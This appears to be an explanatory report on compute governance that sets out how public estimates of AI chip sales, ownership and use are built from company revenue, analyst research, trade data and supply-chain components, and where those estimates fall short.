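# Public data gaps in empirical research on compute governance

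## What compute governance needs to know, and who holds the facts

Compute governance is policy that acts on artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips, data centers and computing work it depends on. In this field, "compute" can mean either computing capacity, the machinery available at a given moment, or computing work, the calculations that the machinery performs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point, a report by nineteen authors from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. It argues that large-scale computing capacity suits regulation because it is detectable (the data centers are huge and draw as much electricity as a small town), excludable (a seller can refuse to hand over a chip), quantifiable, and supplied by very few companies. Some steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms,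 according to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the products on the nuclear exporters' control list.

Compute is "quantifiable" mainly for the companies that make, own and rent AI chips, because they can count them. Almost everyone else has to estimate the number, and some policy decisions depend heavily on those estimates.

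Export controls are one such decision. The United States restricts sales of its most capable AI chips to China. To judge how tight the limit should be, officials need to know how much computing capacity China already has, how much its own factories add and how much arrives despite the rules. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on December 2, Rhodium Group describes a US government still choosing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and judges a middle course more likely.

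Compute governance also involves deciding where to set a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law places duties on a developer. The European Union's AI Act contains one, and so did US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A regulator needs to know how much computation went into existing models to choose the threshold, and how much went into each new model to enforce it.

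Estimates would be even less useful for an international agreement to limit AI development, because each party would want to know that the others had declared all their large clusters (groups of AI chips on one site, usually networked to work together). *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, the research group that produces much of the public data in this area, gives uncertainty ranges that mostly span a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central figure. That may be precise enough to compare two countries, but not to detect an undeclared cluster of a hundred thousand chips.

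### From the factory to the training run

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia data center GPU, a Google TPU, an Amazon Trainium or a Huawei Ascend. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the silicon that carries the logic circuits for most of these chips. A packaging plant then joins the silicon to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the circuits quickly. The measurable quantities at this stage are wafers, memory stacks and packaging capacity. The manufacturers know how much each customer takes, but they do not publish chip counts. Analysts try to estimate the counts from packaging capacity, with mixed success. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used that method to predict that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) later judged this too low, partly because two Amazon campuses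 alone seemed to hold about 1.3 million.

Chip designers know how many chips they sold and to whom, but they mostly publish revenue figures. Nvidia has disclosed the most, including some unit totals for its Hopper and Blackwell generations. AMD reports a single data center figure that combines AI chips with ordinary server processors, and does not regularly give the split. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has. It buys them from the chip company Broadcom, whose reported AI revenue also includes networking equipment.

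The buyer of a chip is often a server assembler, a company that builds chips into working machines. Sellers record revenue when they deliver to this immediate customer, so a chip that counts as sold may still be at the assembler's plant. If the chip crosses a border, a customs office records its value under a product code. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, an unsigned analysis of trade data, warns that these codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. Epoch AI partly gets around this problem by using the fact that plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

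Installing the servers in a data center takes weeks or months more. At this stage, the useful measurements are the number and type of chips, the electrical power and the date the site starts operating. The operator has all of these, the electric utility has the power figures, and local authorities have the building permits. Companies announce some sites but don't disclose others, for commercial and security reasons. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public information on large clusters to show policymakers who had them. Such lists are least complete where secrecy is greatest. Federal Reserve staff (2026), for example, treated the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds.

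The owner of the chips keeps an asset register, while its published accounts typically show total spending on equipment. If the owner rents the chips out, the contract and bills record who gets how much capacity and for how long. The chips may then be used for training, in which a developer builds a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers, or for inference, in which a finished model answers questions or carries out tasks.

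The developer's own logs are the best record of this last step, but the cloud company that rents out the chips also knows a good deal. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what such companies can learn from billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They concluded that this information would probably be enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to add up a customer's total computing work, without reading the customer's code or data. It would not show what data went into a model, and very little of it is public.

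Different organizations hold the facts about a chip at each stage of its sale and use. Nvidia may know who bought a chip but not what it now computes. The developer using it may have that information but not the chip's serial number or previous owner. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry of AI chips that would combine some of these records, but no public equivalent exists.

### Location, ownership, operation and use

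A figure for "Amazon's chips" or "China's chips" could count chips by location, owner, site operator or user, and each can give a different total. For example, Amazon said a million Trainium2 chips would be online at its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, by the end of 2025. Amazon owns the chips and runs the site, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. The million chips would therefore be listed under Amazon in a count by owner and under Anthropic in a count by user.

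Other arrangements are more complicated. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds, the newer and smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, and then rents it to its own customers. Outside investors or a developer may co-own a data center with the technology company whose name is on it, as with Meta's planned Hyperion site.

The distinction between owning and using compute matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. Both rent most of the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Ranking AI developers by the chips they own would therefore greatly understate both companies. Crediting a laboratory with every chip its parent owns can overstate its compute. Google DeepMind, for example, shares Google's chips with Google's search and advertising products and its cloud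 customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI says it is quite unclear which of these uses is largest at the big cloud companies.

In fall 2026, Epoch AI began to estimate the use of computing power directly. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have available, so *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) often infers use from electrical power and spending. The results are especially uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory because each belongs to the company that owns the chips it uses, so there is no rental contract between two companies to provide evidence.

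"Chinese compute" could mean the capacity of chips located in China, chips owned by Chinese companies anywhere, or chips those companies use, including ones they rent abroad. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China exclude rented foreign capacity and list smuggled chips separately. These distinctions matter for policy because a rule against shipping chips to China restricts where the chips go. Unless another rule forbids it, a Chinese company can still rent the same model of chip in another country, and Chinese customs records will not show the rental.

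### Units for capacity and for work

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip's peak speed is the maximum in its specifications, and depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an engineering reference, lists its peak speed as about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

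Real workloads run slower, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. It links capacity to work:

computing work (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilization × running time (seconds)

Suppose an outsider learns that a developer trained a model on 4,000 H100s for 60 days, using 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, the run took about 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 50%, it took about 1.03 × 10^25, which is over the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The outsider could not tell from the chips and dates alone whether the law's extra duties applied.

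Compute governance needs to distinguish training compute, R&D compute and inference compute. Training compute is the FLOP used to produce one model, and the thresholds refer to this total. R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses to build models, including experiments and runs it never releases, so it can be much larger than the training compute of any model the public sees. Inference compute is the computing used to run finished models, for customers or for the developer itself. An estimate of a developer's total chip capacity does not show how the developer divides it among these uses.

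Capacity has a complication of its own, which is that chips differ greatly in speed. By count, China has acquired about 18% of the world's AI chips since 2022, 何 reported from Epoch AI's customs analysis. By computing power its share is only about 10%, because so many of the chips are weaker models. To add unlike chips together, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match them in peak speed:

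H100e = total peak 8-bit speed of the chips (FLOP/s) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s)

Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, or by their 16-bit speed if they have no 8-bit mode. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). About one and a half Trainium2 chips equal one H100e.

This is a measure of theoretical speed, and it describes training better than inference. In training, a chip processes large batches of data at once and uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, so calculation speed tends to be the limit. When a language model answers a question, it generates text one fragment at a time. For each fragment, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again, and they do comparatively few calculations with each number. Serving many users together lets the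 chips do more calculations per read, but memory often remains the limit. *RPU* (2026), a chip-design paper, reports that the problem is getting worse with reasoning models, which write long outputs before they answer, and that utilization falls as a result.

Nvidia's H200 shows this weakness. It has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e. But it has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and reads from it about 43% faster. This makes it the better chip for inference, but H100e doesn't reflect the difference. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore built an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity had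 grown 2.6-fold. Using H100e to track how many agents the world could run would have missed much of that growth.

### The gaps

Smuggled chips are the only item in the table for which probably no one has a complete record, because each smuggler knows only his own shipments. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, treat smuggling to China as an urgent enforcement problem. Researchers look for traces of it in official data. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' customs records and found that China had logged far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia had logged as exports. For the other rows, someone has the facts, and in a few cases the law now requires them to report to a regulator, though seldom to the public.

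| Quantity | Who holds the record | What is published | Substitute source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips made | Chip designers, manufacturers, memory makers | Revenue; a few totals from Nvidia | Revenue divided by estimated prices; analysts' counts; packaging and memory estimates |
| Chips owned | Buyers; sellers' customer ledgers | Total equipment spending; some large purchases | Stock-market filings, sellers' remarks to investors, press reports |
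| Sites | Operators, landlords, electric utilities | Announcements of some projects; building permits | Compiled lists, satellite images, electricity data |
| Training compute | Developers; in part, cloud companies | Figures or technical details for some models | Calculation from model size and data, or from chips and running time |
| Inference compute | Developers; in part, cloud companies | Scattered figures on users and usage | Usage figures, surveys, spending, chip capacity |
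| Illicit chips | Smugglers and buyers, each for their own deals | Court cases and enforcement notices | Mismatched customs records, court files, informants |

Many of the substitute figures share inputs. Epoch AI bases its ownership estimates on its sales estimates, and draws on the ownership estimates to estimate how much compute each developer uses. A wrong assumption about the average price of a chip would therefore distort both the sales and ownership estimates, and could distort the usage estimates too. The sales and ownership estimates also rely on research by analysts, who choose how much of it to make public. Two such estimates may agree because they started from the same number.

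## Company accounts and analyst estimates: how many AI chips have been sold

Companies publish few unit sales figures, so public counts of AI chips mostly start from revenue. The most complete counts are in Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset, which uses a different method for each company depending on what the company discloses. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI divides AI chip revenue by an estimated price. Nvidia has also disclosed just enough about its unit sales to test the result.

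### Nvidia: dividing revenue by price

Nvidia reports revenue for its data center division and splits it into compute and networking. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the year after. Compute revenue includes the ordinary processors and connections that Nvidia sells alongside its AI chips, as well as some software and cloud rental (about $2 billion in 2024). Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware.

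The next step is to split that revenue by chip model. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives disclose some figures when they discuss results with investors. They reported $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation that followed Hopper (the H100 and H200), for the quarter ending in January 2025. In the following quarter, Blackwell accounted for nearly 70% of data center compute revenue. For the reduced-performance chips that Nvidia designed for China, Epoch AI relies instead on China's share of sales, which was 19% of data center revenue while the H800 was on the market. It sets sales of the L40, a lesser data center chip, to zero because so little information is available.

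Prices are the least certain input. Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for its current flagship chips, so the researchers choose a price range for each chip based on press reports and analysts' estimates.

| Chip | Period | Assumed price per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
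| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 (reduced Hopper for China) | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| B200 in GB200 systems (Blackwell) | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 in GB300 systems (Blackwell) | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The ranges are wide partly because a reported "chip price" may be the price of the chip alone or its share of a complete server's price. In one cost breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38% more than the eight chips. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the others, so server parts raise Nvidia's revenue per chip by an unknown amount, probably well below 38%. Epoch AI calls its GB200 range a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one.

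For example, dividing the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue by $42,000 a chip gives about 262,000 chips, and dividing it by $33,000 gives about 333,000. That fiscal quarter ran from late October to late January, so if sales were steady, about 70% of the chips, or roughly 180,000 to 230,000, were sold in the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 201,000. The full model draws thousands of combinations of prices and revenue shares from their ranges and reports the spread of the results.

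### Testing the method against Nvidia's own figures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures on stage in Washington in October 2025. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* reported $100 billion of revenue from Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped, excluding China. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) put the number of Hopper GPUs at 4 million. Dividing the Hopper revenue by the number of Hopper GPUs gives an average price of $25,000.

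An average price of $25,000 per Hopper doesn't fit Nvidia's accounts very well. Epoch AI multiplies each quarter's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share and gets a total of about $126 billion. At $25,000 a chip, that would mean 5 million Hoppers, and it is hard to see why Huang would have rounded that down to 4 million. At $30,000, it would mean about 4.2 million, which he could reasonably have rounded to 4 million. So the average price was probably closer to $30,000, unless the $126 billion is too high. It may be, because it includes some server parts and any L40 sales. But L40s could explain the gap only if Nvidia had sold nearly $20 billion of them, and one analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023.

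The finished model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers through October 2025, about 8% above Huang's figure. The close match is slightly weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it appears, because Epoch AI had raised its price assumptions a little after seeing the disclosure.

A Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, and small print on Huang's slide showed that he counted each piece as a GPU. His six million Blackwell GPUs were therefore three million chips. The model's estimate is 2.54 million chips, about 15% fewer. Rounding can't explain the difference, since 2.54 million chips would be about five million GPUs by Huang's count.

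The midpoints of the price ranges imply that Nvidia earned about $100 billion from those 2.54 million chips. If the same revenue came from three million chips, the average price would be about $33,000, the bottom of the range for the cheaper GB200. So the assumed prices may be too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper standalone versions than the model allows. The researchers may also have counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. That would partly explain why the Hopper count is high and the Blackwell count is low. But moving about $9 billion, enough to bring Hopper down to 4 million chips, would add only some 220,000 Blackwells, about half the shortfall.

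For a model built on press reports of prices, errors of 8% and 15% are good. Company figures also need care. In March 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported that Nvidia had already sold more than 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs that year to the four largest US cloud companies. Even after halving, that is 1.8 million chips, while Nvidia's Blackwell revenue through January would account for only about 300,000. The figure must include orders that Nvidia had yet to deliver, so treating it as a count of existing chips would have overstated the number several times over.

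Huang's October forecast of 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026 (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell) likewise means about 10 million chips. According to Nvidia, at the company's 2026 conference he forecast at least $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through 2027, but a forecast in dollars can't be used to check a chip count.

### Other designers

AMD, like Nvidia, sells its AI chips to outside customers, so dividing revenue by price can in principle give an estimate of its sales too. But Epoch AI first has to separate revenue from AMD's Instinct AI chips from the rest of its data center revenue. It has one firm annual figure, AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. For the third quarter of 2025, it could only guess that Instinct brought in between about a third and a half of AMD's $4.34 billion in data center revenue.

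Google's spending on TPUs can be estimated from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives said that roughly 65% to 70% of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, came from custom AI processors and the rest from networking products. Meta, the other main customer for custom processors, spent about $987 million with Broadcom, which it had to disclose only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on its board. That leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates the 2025 figure at around $12 billion.

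Since Google has been the only buyer, TPUs have no market price. The researchers instead estimate what a TPU costs to make, by adding up silicon, memory, packaging, and the board and assembly, and then add Broadcom's profit:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, so Google would pay $11,500 to $13,750 at a 60% margin. The margin is also uncertain, plausibly 50% to 65%, and the model's median price is $12,000. Outside estimates of the price include $8,000, $12,000 and $13,000.

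The mix of TPU models matters even more than the price. In Epoch AI's figures, a billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the small v5e chips, equal to roughly 74,000 H100e, or about 244,000 of the newer v6e, equal to roughly 226,000 H100e and three times the computing capacity. Google doesn't say when production switched between models, so Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with experts. In January 2026, it revised its assumptions after such advice, mainly to make the switches faster. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their total capacity by 36%.

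The subtraction has become harder in 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, in addition to TPUs for Google. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in a single quarter, more than in all of its 2024 fiscal year. An error of a few percentage points in the TPU share now amounts to hundreds of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of chips.

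Amazon keeps the Trainium chips it designs, either renting them out or using them itself, so there is no sales revenue to divide by a chip price. Epoch AI (You et al.) first based its estimate on data centers. It believed that two campuses built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which gave an estimate of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

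Both inputs had been inaccurate. The newer estimate for the two campuses is about a million chips at the end of 2025, and those make up closer to three-quarters of the total than half. Even with better inputs, the data center method gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The Morgan Stanley forecast that You and colleagues had dismissed as too low turned out to be about right. Amazon's number is also ambiguous, since "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the company gave the number five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that these ambiguities might add an error of around 10%. The estimate is far better than before, but it depends on a single sentence from Amazon, and there is no equivalent for the newer Trainium3, which the dataset leaves out.

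Huawei publishes no count of its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI combines the estimates of outside analysts. Its best guess for 2025 is about 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the more powerful 910C, although the analysts disagree considerably about both. Epoch prefers the figures from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, partly because they are far more detailed than the others, which makes them easier to examine but not necessarily more accurate. In a note in its January 2026 table, Epoch advises users not to take the Huawei error ranges too literally.

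Surprisingly, Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, gives unit sales in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, including small, cheap chips for use outside data centers, which have to be subtracted to estimate its AI chip sales. Epoch AI uses growth rates in the report to calculate that Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 39,000. It assumes that the 25,000 were the company's AI chip, the Siyuan 590, and that the other 14,000 or so were small chips. The small chips earned 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 471 yuan each. At the same price, small-chip revenue in 2025 would correspond to about 7,200 units, which leaves roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

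The count assumes that everything Cambricon made in 2024 was a Siyuan 590, which means that all the small chips it sold came out of stock. That seems odd, but independent estimates also put sales of the 590 at 25,000 to 26,000 that year, and the small chips hardly affect the 2025 figure. The count is probably the most solid for any Chinese designer. It has little effect on the world total, because each Siyuan 590 equals only about 0.26 H100e, so a year's sales come to less than 30,000 H100e.

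The weaker estimates have a limited effect on the world total because Nvidia chips make up about two-thirds of it. The original Trainium2 count was nearly 80% too high, but the excess was only about 730,000 H100e, or about 4% of all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. The same mistake would have been serious in an estimate of Anthropic's capacity.

### Checking the counts against factory output

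Every advanced AI chip uses inputs that are in short supply, so a count of chips can be compared with world production of those inputs. Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset is designed for this comparison. It covers logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and CoWoS, the advanced TSMC packaging that connects logic and memory through a thin layer of silicon wiring (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*).

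Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by what each chip needs, and adds an allowance for parts that fail during production. Because factories use the inputs before the finished chip is sold, it shifts this demand back by eight to ten weeks. It then estimates supply in a different way for each input:

- For wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue by a price. TSMC earned about $8 billion from its 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 each makes 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000.
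- For packaging, TSMC publishes no capacity figures, so the researchers take year-end estimates from industry reports and draw a straight line between them.
- For memory, they divide a manufacturer's revenue from high-bandwidth memory by its estimated market share.

By this estimate, the four designers used about 87% of the packaging, 90% of the memory and 10% of the advanced logic wafers in 2025. In an earlier version, Epoch AI estimated over 90% for both packaging and memory, and about 12% for logic.

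The packaging share limits how far the chip counts can be too low. If the four designers used 87% of all packaging, the true number of chips could be at most about 15% higher, even if nobody else used any. The wafer share doesn't provide a useful limit, because the designers could have used several times as many wafers without exhausting the supply. An overcount is harder to detect, because unless it pushes estimated demand above total supply, it only makes the unassigned remainder look smaller than it is.

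The check also cannot settle the disagreement over the number of Blackwells. Nvidia used an estimated 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025. If all of them had gone into 2.54 million Blackwells, making 3 million would have required about 68,000 more wafers. About 84,000 wafers were unassigned, so both counts are consistent with the wafer supply.

The comparison is not fully independent, because it takes the number of chips from the AI Chip Sales dataset. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that any error there "propagates downstream". Some errors could also go unnoticed because their effects offset each other. For example, if the researchers overestimate the price of memory and use that price in both datasets, they will overestimate the cost of making each TPU and so count too few TPUs. But they will also overestimate the dollar value of the memory in each TPU, so their estimate of total memory demand will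 look about right.

Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. The largest gap is for Google in 2025, where JP Morgan estimated 96,000 and Epoch AI 81,000. JP Morgan counts all of Broadcom's custom chips together, which may explain the difference, but its method isn't public. The industry site SemiWiki gives similar shares for Google and AMD, but Epoch AI also used it as a source for the total packaging supply, so the match is weaker evidence.

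The components data are most useful for finding chips and parts that don't show up in sales revenue. In the last quarter of 2024, about $2.65 billion of high-bandwidth memory, over a third of the world's supply, went somewhere other than the four designers. This matches reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent these companies about 7 million memory stacks in December, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. In the next quarter, the memory not going to the four designers fell to about $940 million.

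Revenue also excludes finished chips that nobody has bought. When the United States stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing this by the production cost gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports. Reuters reported that Nvidia had another 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025. A policymaker who wants to know how many chips exist would have to count these, but a sales dataset leaves them out until they are sold.

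### What paid analysts know

Almost every estimate so far relies partly on commercial research. SemiAnalysis supplied prices for Nvidia's chips, the counts for Huawei and the growth pattern for Trainium. Bank analysts supplied packaging figures and server prices, and the market research company IDC provided supporting evidence for Cambricon's 2024 sales. These firms track orders through the supply chain and sell what they learn to investors and companies.

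Analysts sometimes know things months before the public does. In an article about the TPUv7, SemiAnalysis writes that it told clients in early August of a large increase in TPU orders for 2026, and in early September that Anthropic would be a major customer, with demand for at least a million TPUs. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal in October. This is evidence that the firm has good sources, but the firm chose to advertise this success, and people who don't subscribe can't see how many of its other predictions failed.

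Epoch AI notes that the analysts it consulted on Cambricon don't publish the models behind their estimates, so it treats each estimate as a single figure with no error range. SemiAnalysis hasn't published its absolute count of Trainium chips. Epoch AI measured the bars in a SemiAnalysis chart to work out how production grew from quarter to quarter, and found the total elsewhere.

When analysts disagree, outsiders have little basis for choosing between them. HSBC put the price of a server rack with 72 Blackwell chips at $2.6 million, while SemiAnalysis said $3.2 million to $3.5 million. For a given amount of revenue, the lower price implies roughly a quarter to a third more chips. One firm may have had better information, or they may have included different equipment or asked about different customers. Epoch AI publishes the code for its Nvidia, AMD and TPU models, so a critic can change a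 price and see how the estimate changes, but many of the prices in that code come from analysts whose work the critic can't inspect.

### Totals and growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) when the dataset launched in January 2026. Epoch AI's current methodology gives about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, over half of it in that year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, also gives roughly 20 million, but counts chips rather than H100e. The two figures are close because chips much faster than an H100 happen to offset much slower ones. Nvidia accounts for about half of the chips and over 66% of the capacity.

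These totals cover chips that the designers have delivered, whether or not anyone has installed them. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have since broken or gone out of use, but the stock is so new that this probably matters little. The totals also omit chips from smaller designers, including Microsoft, Meta, Intel and Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these make up less than 10% of the world's capacity, partly because it expects it would have heard about any company that had grown as large as AMD.

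Figures for 2026 so far cover some sellers better than others. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on November 4 that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with a total capacity of 2 million H100 equivalents, double that of the previous quarter.

Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which are easy to confuse because some describe the total stock of chips and others the amount sold in each period.

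| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total capacity, Nvidia only | Since 2019 (older estimate) | 2.3-fold |
| Total capacity, all designers covered | Since 2022 (January 2026 estimate) | 3.3-fold |
| Total capacity, all designers covered | 2025 | 3-fold |
| New capacity sold per quarter | 2023 | About 6-fold |
| New capacity sold per quarter | Since 2024 | About 2.5-fold |

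According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capacity tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. If growth stays near that pace, a law requiring sellers to report only new sales would cover most of the world's AI chips within about a year.

The last two rows come from an October 29, 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You. They found that the new capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Growth was much faster in 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 led a surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded revenue from Rubin in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

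## Stock-market filings and contracts: who owns, rents and spends

Sales totals don't show who has the chips, because chip designers rarely name their customers. AI Chip Owners, another Epoch AI dataset, divides the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 among the largest buyers. Prospectuses, which companies publish before they first sell shares to the public, are better evidence of what a developer spends. Four AI developers have published one in about the past year: MiniMax and Z.ai in China, and SpaceX and Anthropic in the United States.

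### Dividing the chips among owners

Some chips are easy to assign. Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google and Trainiums to Amazon. China gets Huawei's chips, along with most of the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules. The hard part is the rest of Nvidia's output. For each large customer, the calculation is:

Nvidia chips owned = all Nvidia chips sold × the customer's share of Nvidia's sales

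The total comes from the AI Chip Sales dataset. The shares are largely educated guesses based on Nvidia's remarks to investors, the buyers' capital spending, press reports of big purchases and what analysts publish. The evidence is thinnest for most hyperscalers before 2024 and for Oracle before 2025, so the researchers use wider ranges for those periods. They estimate the share held by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from the capacity of its operating data centers.

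Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimates that Google owns the most compute, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that is TPUs, with a 90% interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together own over 70% of the world total. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers. This Chinese share excludes smuggled chips and is about half the share in Epoch AI's later customs analysis.

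The order of the companies can be more certain than their intervals suggest. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 8 and 12 million chips, of which company A bought 20% and company B 15%. A then has 1.6 to 2.4 million and B has 1.2 to 1.8 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more chips in every case, because an error in Nvidia's total changes both figures by the same proportion.

The dataset puts a large remainder in a category called "Other". This category includes CoreWeave, the biggest neocloud, which probably owned more computing capacity than xAI at the end of 2025, although xAI has its own entry. It also includes many of the projects that governments outside the United States support, which made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. The dataset doesn't show which country any of the chips are in.

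Most importantly, the ranking records who owns chips, not who uses them. Rented chips count toward the cloud company, so the ranking gives almost no information about OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's entry can also mislead, because Meta rents extra capacity from Google and CoreWeave and uses many of its own chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

Recent financing deals make even ownership hard to define. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by the investor platform Augment, describes a reported plan for a special-purpose vehicle (a company set up for a single transaction) to borrow about $36 billion, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Epoch AI informally attributes chips to whoever seems to control them, and has credited some jointly owned chips to xAI. Following that precedent, it might credit these TPUs to Anthropic, but its rule for rented chips suggests it would not.

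### How much of R&D spending goes to final training runs

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses disclose their spending on R&D compute, which AI developers almost never publish. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these sums with the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models each company released.

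The prospectuses don't give that cost, but the companies have published most of their models, so Epoch AI can estimate the FLOP that went into each one. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in parentheses is the work one chip does in an hour (3,600 seconds). They assume the chip is Nvidia's H800, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For most training, they assume utilization of 15% to 35%. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. Utilization is lower in this stage because making the attempts is inference.

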